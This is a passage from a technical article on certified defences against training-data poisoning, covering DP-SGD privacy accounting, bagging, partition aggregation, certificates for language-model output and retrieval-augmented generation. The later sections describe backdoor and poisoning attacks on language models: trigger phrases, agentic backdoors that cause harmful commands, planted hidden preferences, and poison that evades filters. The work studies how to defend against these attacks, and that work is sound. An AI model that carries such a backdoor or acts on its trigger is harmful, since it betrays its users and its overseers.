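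For Gaussian noise the maximum has a simple form. If the k changes together move the output by at most r standard deviations, then

J(D′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(J(D)) − r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the noisy count, r = k/20. Suppose the clean count is 40 and the cost is 1 when the noisy count is at least 40, so that J(D) = 0.5. The table compares this bound with group privacy, first for the usual pair and then for the one-change pair that gives the best result at each k.

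| Changes (k) | Group privacy from (0.16, 0.00001) | Group privacy from the best pair | Full profile for k changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.148 | 0.159 |
| 40 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.023 |

For ten changes, almost all of the loss comes from the choice of pair. For forty, extending a one-change guarantee step by step causes a substantial loss even with the best pair. The bounds in the last column can't be improved, because a spammer who gets k of the reports withdrawn reduces the expected cost to exactly the value shown.

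At ten changes, the maximum occurs at ε = 0.125 and δ = 0.15, a far larger δ than privacy engineers would accept.

### The same calculation for vote shares

Saxena and colleagues apply the formula to certified predictions. Let p₁ be the leading label's share of the votes on clean data and p₂ the runner-up's. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

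The first term is the lowest share the leader can have after the attack. The second term is the lowest combined share of all labels except the runner-up, so subtracting it from 1 gives the runner-up's highest share. Each term is the cost bound from the previous section, with a vote share in place of J(D).

Suppose each change again shifts the Gaussian noise by a twentieth of its standard deviation, and the shares are 70% and 20%. The full privacy profile then certifies 13 changes, while group privacy from the pair (0.16, 0.00001) certifies 3.

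With only two labels, 1 − p₂ equals p₁, so the two terms are equal and the condition reduces to whether the leading label keeps more than half of the votes. This removes the weakness in Xie and colleagues' formula, which compared two worst cases that cannot happen together.

### Insertions and deletions in DP-SGD

DP-SGD is harder to analyse than a single noisy count because it draws random batches and runs for thousands of steps. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) suggested a better way than group privacy to handle k changed items. If each item enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of changed items in the batch follows a binomial distribution, and one can calculate the privacy loss directly from that distribution.

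Saxena and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Schuchardt and colleagues that also separates insertions from deletions. Suppose the attacker deletes d items and inserts a items. At each step on clean data, some number i of the d items enters the batch, and after clipping they can move the sum of gradients by at most i. On poisoned data, some number j of the inserted items enters instead. In the worst case they push the sum in the opposite direction, by j. With the clipping threshold set to 1, the analysis can therefore replace a step of training, with its millions of parameters, by two distributions on a line:

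- on clean data, a mixture of Gaussians centred at i = 0, 1, …, d, with binomial weights;
- on poisoned data, a mixture centred at −j for j = 0, 1, …, a, also with binomial weights.

These form a dominating pair, meaning that at every ε their hockey-stick divergence is at least as large as that between any two real training steps whose data differ by those changes.

An attacker making 100 changes can divide them between insertions and deletions in 101 ways. Saxena and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each combination and use the lowest. The alternative is to build a single curve from the largest δ over all 101 combinations at each ε, but that curve describes an attacker who mostly inserts items at one ε and mostly deletes them at another, which is impossible in a single attack. In an example with 100 changes, the separate bounds gave a strictly better trade-off function than the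 single curve.

The next task is to combine the steps. For an outcome y, the privacy loss is L = ln(P(y)/Q(y)), and the losses from successive steps add up. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, which a computer can calculate after dividing the possible losses into small intervals. Saxena and colleagues used Google's differential privacy library, which gives an upper bound on the true profile. From the distribution of the total loss,

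δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))],

with the average taken over outcomes on clean data. Steps of different kinds can go into the same sum.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the correction to the 2023 certificates

The experiments used DP-SGD to fine-tune ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The average batch size was 128, the noise was three times the clipping threshold, and the main tests made eight passes through the data. The certificates cover changes only to MNIST or CIFAR-10, so they would not cover poisoning of ImageNet.

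Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than with the 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues. They give the accuracies only in graphs, but the certificates can be roughly calculated from the training settings. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, and with this much noise the whole run behaves almost like one Gaussian mechanism, as Saxena and colleagues also observed. Each inserted or deleted image then moves the result by about 0.049 standard deviations. If 99% of the trained models give a test image the same label, the prediction is safe against about 47 insertions or deletions, and if 90% agree, it is safe against about 26.

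They also corrected the 2023 group-privacy theorem, which treats a batch with several changed items as if only one had changed. k changed items can move the sum of gradients k times as far as one, so the corrected theorem divides the noise level by k.

The correction makes the theorem valid, at a high price. It assumes that if any changed item enters a batch, all k of them might as well have done so. With 47 changed images in CIFAR-10, about 11% of batches contain at least one of them, but fewer than 1% contain two or more. The binomial calculation takes account of this. A rough comparison for the image with 99% agreement, at the same training settings and ignoring sampling error, shows how much it matters:

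| Analysis | Changes certified |
|---|---|
| 2023 theorem, with the error | about 30 |
| 2023 theorem, corrected | 4 |
| Full profile with binomial weights | about 47 |

The faulty theorem gave a smaller number than the full profile here because the looseness of its other steps outweighed the mistake. Some certificates published in 2023 may therefore be true even though their proof fails. The size of the error depends on the noise level and batch size, so confirming these certificates would require recalculating each one at its original settings.

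### Poisoned training data and an altered test input

Backdoor attacks alter both the training data and the test input. A certificate that covers only changes to the training data holds only if the test input is unaltered, and one that covers only changes to the test input holds only if the training data is clean. Multiplying or adding the two guarantees usually gives a loose bound.

The privacy profile covers changes to the training data and the test image together. Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each test image and count it as one more step in the sum of privacy losses. For two Gaussian mechanisms, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If the attacker can move a CIFAR-10 test image by as much as one standard deviation of the test noise, and 99% of the votes on noisy copies still agree, the limit on the training changes falls only from about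 47 to about 42.

They derived a similar rule for partition aggregation with a randomly chosen model. If the attacker changes k of the N parts, the profile of the whole procedure is

k/N + (1 − k/N) · δ_test(ε),

where δ_test is the profile of the noise on the test input. With probability k/N the attacker gets a model trained on a changed part, and the bound treats that case as lost. Otherwise the model is clean and only the trigger can help. Take 100 parts, ten of them changed, and a trigger that moves the input by one standard deviation. A label with 90% of the expected vote keeps at least 53%.

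### Four separate limits on the attacker

An attacker who can insert whole images is much stronger than one who can only alter existing ones. Rose and Oprea describe the weaker attacker with four numbers: how many training items can change, how far each item's features (pixel values, for images) can move, how far its label can move, and how far the test input can move. Some earlier threat models are special cases of this one. Jia and colleagues, in their work on bagging, considered an attacker who can change features and labels freely but can't change the test input, while Rosenfeld and colleagues considered one who can change only labels.

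The defence uses bagging and adds noise to the features, and possibly the labels, of each random subsample, or bag. It also adds noise to the test input. Unlike DP-SGD, this method puts the randomness in the data, so it works with any learning algorithm.

The proof uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

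D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)].

This family includes total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the hockey-stick divergence (with a small adjustment for negative ε). Each one limits how far the attack can shift the votes. The certificate then comes from a small optimisation problem whose three unknowns are the vote shares of the leader, the runner-up and all other labels after the attack. If the leader stays ahead for every combination of shares that satisfies the limits, the prediction is certified. Dvijotham and colleagues proved in 2020 that the exact hockey-stick divergences are enough for the best certificate that vote shares alone can support.

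The calculation groups the possible bags by s, the number of changed items they contain. If each changed item can move by at most b and the noise has standard deviation σ, the whole bag moves by at most b√s/σ standard deviations. Averaging the divergence over the binomial distribution of s gives a bound for the whole procedure.

Suppose 1% of the items are poisoned, each bag has 100 items, and each poisoned image may move by a distance of 1, enough to turn one pixel from black to white or to change 100 pixels by a tenth of that range. About 63% of bags contain a poisoned item, so the total variation distance under plain bagging can reach 0.63. Noise with σ = 0.5 lowers this limit to 0.48, and σ = 1 lowers it to 0.29. With two labels, the leading label needs a clean share above 50% plus this limit. By this measure, plain bagging can certify nothing, while the two noise levels require shares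 above 98% and 79%. If the attacker can also move the test image by 1, the limit for σ = 0.5 rises to 0.81.

Adding noise to bags requires much less noise than adding it to the whole training set. In MNIST-1-7, 2% of the training set is 260 images, and changing them can move the training set by √260, or about 16. A bag of 100 contains two of these images on average, and changing those can move the bag by only about 1.4. This explains why Rose and Oprea could still certify backdoor attacks at poisoning rates where they could not certify any by adding noise to the whole training set.

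Of the three kinds of noise tested on MNIST, Gaussian noise usually gave the highest certified accuracy. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes and less than about 1.2% of the data was poisoned. Laplace noise slightly beat Gaussian noise under the same kind of limit when about 1.5% or more of the data was poisoned.

Label noise was harder to use because each training item has only one label, so changing it destroys more information than changing a few pixels. When the attacker could alter both features and labels, adding noise to both improved on plain bagging only for the two-class tasks. On MNIST-1-7, strong noise extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images.

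Rose and Oprea also recovered the exact certificates of BagFlip, a 2022 method that combines bagging with randomly changed pixel values and labels. BagFlip treats the label as another feature, so features and labels must share the same set of values and the same noise, while the newer framework allows them to differ.

Its guarantees cover only replacements, while the DP-SGD analysis covers insertions and deletions. The frameworks overlap elsewhere, and Rose and Oprea rederived Saxena and colleagues' partition-aggregation rule from f-divergences.

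### The price in models and accuracy

Both methods need many trained models to estimate vote shares. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for each MNIST configuration and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 configuration. They allowed a 0.1% chance of any error across the whole test set, so the chance of error allowed for each of the 10,000 images is very small. Even if all 1,000 models agree on an image, this shows only that the true share is above about 98%. With 10,000 models, the lower bound is 99.8%. At the DP-SGD settings above, those shares would certify about 42 and 58 changes, so training ten times as many models would add 16 changes to the guarantee.

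Because noise reduces accuracy, plain bagging always had the highest accuracy on clean MNIST data in Rose and Oprea's comparison. If the attacker can change each image a lot, the noise needed to hide the change makes the images unrecognisable, and plain bagging is the better choice.

In DP-SGD, longer training weakens the certificate at a given level of agreement, because changed items get more chances to enter a batch. By the same rough calculation, going from 8 to 15 passes through CIFAR-10 reduces the certificate at 99% agreement from about 47 changes to 34. The extra training helps only for images on which it raises agreement enough to offset this reduction.

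Better accounting alone can't remove these drawbacks. For the DP-SGD procedure, Saxena and colleagues proved that their certificate is the best possible for someone who knows only the vote shares and treats the rest of the model as a black box. A larger certificate would have to use facts about the particular learner or dataset.

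## 2026: certificates for text generated by language models

Suppose the mail service adds a language model that writes a short assessment of every invoice its users receive. Trained on clean data, the model begins one assessment with "This invoice looks suspicious", but after a spammer poisons the training data, it begins with "This invoice seems suspicious". The change is harmless, but a certified prediction would count it as a successful attack, just like a change to "This invoice looks genuine". Any change matters for a spam filter because it has only two verdicts, whereas a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and many sequences of tokens mean the same thing.

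A second problem with text is that the model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four are fixed, so it no longer applies if poisoning changes any of them. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) dealt with both problems in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* by certifying two separate properties, stability and validity.

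### Stability and validity

An output is stable at attack size k if making at most k changes to the dataset cannot alter any of its tokens. To certify the first L tokens, the defender calculates a certificate for each position, given the clean tokens before it, and takes the smallest. This is sound because all tokens before the first one the attacker changes are still clean.

An output is valid at attack size k if no poisoned dataset within that size makes the model produce anything on a list of harmful outputs. The attack cost C is 0 if the output is on the list and 1 otherwise, so validity means that C stays at 1. For stability, C would be 0 for every output that differs from the clean one. The attacker has far fewer ways to succeed against validity than against stability, so validity certificates can cover larger attacks.

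For a harmful phrase, the defender checks each token in turn, giving the models the prompt and the earlier part of the phrase. Each check gives a lower bound on the number of changes the attacker needs. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest of these bounds. The largest is also valid for the whole phrase, because the attacker needs every token to win its vote (own derivation). If the first token takes at least 3 changes and the second at least 17, the phrase takes at least 17.

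A certificate covers only the harmful wordings on its list, and nobody can list them all. For example, a certificate against "looks genuine" doesn't cover "is safe to pay". Validity therefore works best where there are few possible outputs, as when a model has to choose from a fixed set of tools.

### Moving votes to a harmful word

The method applies partition aggregation to each token, so each training item the attacker inserts or deletes can again change at most one model's vote.

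Suppose 100 models vote on the word after "This invoice looks", and the spammer wants "genuine". The cheapest attack takes votes from whichever word is leading and gives them to the target. Once the leader has fallen level with the runner-up, the attacker takes votes from both:

| Votes moved | suspicious | unusual | odd | genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
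| 17 | 27 | 26 | 20 | 27 |
| 18 | 26 | 26 | 20 | 28 |

An attacker must move 17 votes for "genuine" to tie and 18 for it to win outright, so 16 changes can never produce it. The stability certificate covers only 4 changes, because a fifth could bring "unusual" level with "suspicious". Comparing "genuine" with "suspicious" alone would give a tie after 15 moved votes, but the attacker must also take votes from "unusual".

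The last line of the printed algorithm returns 27 for this table, because it includes the ten votes that "genuine" had at the start. Subtracting them gives the correct answer, 17. If the experiments used the printed line, their certificates are too large wherever the harmful output already had some votes.

### Tool calls and preference training

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and treated every valid tool call except the predicted one as harmful. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a harmful call. Altering an example counts as two changes, so this is about 125 altered examples.

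The voting models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the 500 models about six times faster to run, because they could share the rest of the computation. It also lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

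The second experiment used preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Three models of one to four billion parameters learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely. With only 20 parts, no certificate could go much beyond 10 changes. These are the results for the smallest model under ordinary voting:

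| Changes (k) | First token certified unchanged | First token certified not harmful | Average stable tokens | Average tokens before the harmful text could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 0.5 | 9.2 |

Run-off voting raised the average stable length to about eight tokens for all three models, but only against a single change. Eight tokens are roughly enough for "I am sorry, I can't help with", but not for a whole answer. Against nine changes, the average stable length was about one token.

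Ghitu and Wicker also certified batches of 100 prompts together, since one poisoned dataset has to cause every failure in the batch. At nine changes, this raised the share of first tokens certified not harmful to between 92.6% and 99%. However, the printed optimisation problem reverses a condition, so the attacker can change only models that already vote for the harmful token. The accompanying explanation states the condition correctly, so these figures are sound only if the code followed the explanation.

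Voting on five-token phrases cuts the computation for validity checks to about a fifth. The certificates were similar at the start of a response and larger later, because the models tended to give the same stock refusals.

Ghitu and Wicker's experiments don't establish their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is much more secure than DPO. The supervised models voted in groups of 500 and the DPO models in groups of 20, so the largest possible certificates were about 250 and 10 whatever the training method. The two methods were also tested on different tasks.

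They also tested an actual backdoor attack on DPO, in which a trigger phrase made the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. In the worst cases, the attack succeeded 40–48% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against the vote. The attack poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, so the result can't be used to judge whether the certificates are tight. Some of the protection may also come from shorter training, because each voting model was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

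### Tuning by majority vote

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents BBoxER, a method that limits poisoning by letting very little information from the data reach the model. It is designed as a last stage of training for a language model that already works. In each round, an algorithm proposes a small modification, and the modified model is compared with an earlier one using user judgments or test questions. The algorithm receives only the majority result, which it uses to choose its next modification.

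Let b be the number of rounds, s the number of preferences in each round, and m the number of preferences an attacker can alter per round. The printed theorem states that

P(the final model changes) ≤ b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

The attacker can reverse a majority only if the honest count for one model is within m of s/2. At most 2m + 1 whole numbers are that close. If each honest preference is an independent draw, no single count is very likely when s is large. The risk in one round is at most the number of close counts times the highest probability any of them can have, and adding this bound over all rounds gives the factor b.

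The printed limit on that highest probability, 1/√(2πs), is too small by a factor of two. With two evenly split voters, for example, the chance of a 1–1 tie is 0.5, but the formula allows only 0.28. The correct bound is therefore

P(the final model changes) ≤ 2b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

If the mail service runs 150 rounds with 100 million preferences in each, and a spammer alters ten per round, the corrected bound is 2 × 150 × 21/25,066, or about 25%, compared with 13% from the printed bound. At 42 altered preferences per round, the corrected bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

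This also gives an additive bound for any cost with range R (own derivation). The cost can change only if the final model changes, so its expected value changes by at most R times the probability that the model changes. In the example, altering ten preferences per round can raise the chance of any particular harmful behaviour by at most 25 percentage points.

This guarantee averages over the honest users' preferences, whereas differential privacy averages over noise that the defender adds. It holds even if the attacker sees every honest preference in a round before choosing which to alter, because the proof counts a round as lost whenever some set of m alterations could reverse its result. But the defender has to assume that honest preferences are independent and that each round brings fresh ones. A news story that sways many users at once would break the independence assumption.

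The bound is useful only with a very large number of users. With 150 rounds and one altered preference per round, keeping the bound below 10% requires about 13 million preferences per round. Labiad and colleagues showed that the method can improve real models, raising one three-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 80.0% to 82.9%. But that run used 7,473 problems, and with that many, even the printed bound exceeds 100% after a single alteration. The theorem covers only this last stage, so a backdoor already in the model may remain.

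### Corrupted documents at the time of the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and add the results to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection without changing the training data. Certificates for these systems use similar voting ideas, but k is measured in retrieved passages.

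*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which divides retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. One version keeps only keywords that appear in many answers, and another combines the probabilities for each next token. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, it certified a correct answer regardless of what a small number of malicious passages contained.

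*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per question to about 6 seconds, from about 27 for RobustRAG. It represents small sets of passages as vectors, finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, and gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the set at the ball's centre. This cut the success rate of attacks to as low as 1%.

Its certificate limits how far poisoning can move the central vector, but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct. In the main tests, the average limits under attack ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees, and two vectors at 90 degrees have zero similarity by the measure used. The proof also holds only if more than half of the sets are free of poison. With eight passages in sets of three, one poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, but two leave only 20.

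### Certified sizes and measured attacks

The certificate for tool calls covers 249 changes to the fine-tuning examples and assumes that the original model is clean. It therefore doesn't cover the attack by Souly and colleagues, even though the number of poisoned documents was similar: 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they trained from scratch. Those documents were in the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns.

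Partition aggregation could in principle cover pretraining too. Certifying a token against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 separately pretrained models. The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting the same text 501 ways would leave about 520 million tokens for each model. Under the study's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of only 26 million parameters (own derivation).

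Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that such backdoors can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They tried each test prompt 32 times and measured the share of prompts that produced the harmful command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, this share was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion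 and 93% at 4 billion. With the weaker trigger, it reached only about 10% for the largest model. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4% in a single run, so this attack needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million parameters. They also estimated by simulation that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through public web comments would get past the usual collection and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages.

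Filters thus make attacks harder, but an attacker can compensate by adding more poisoned documents. A filter that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents still leaves 250. Hu and colleagues add that their poison could look like ordinary prose, which would leave a filter little to detect.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering fine-tuning data could stop an attack that gave models a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. None of 11 defences reliably stopped it. One removed suspicious examples using a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and another had a different model rewrite every response. Examining the fine-tuned model sometimes revealed the attack.

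Most of those datasets were entirely poisoned, as if the attacker had supplied all the fine-tuning data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that it depended on the number. A certificate for a few hundred changes does not protect against a supplier who controls all 52,000 examples.
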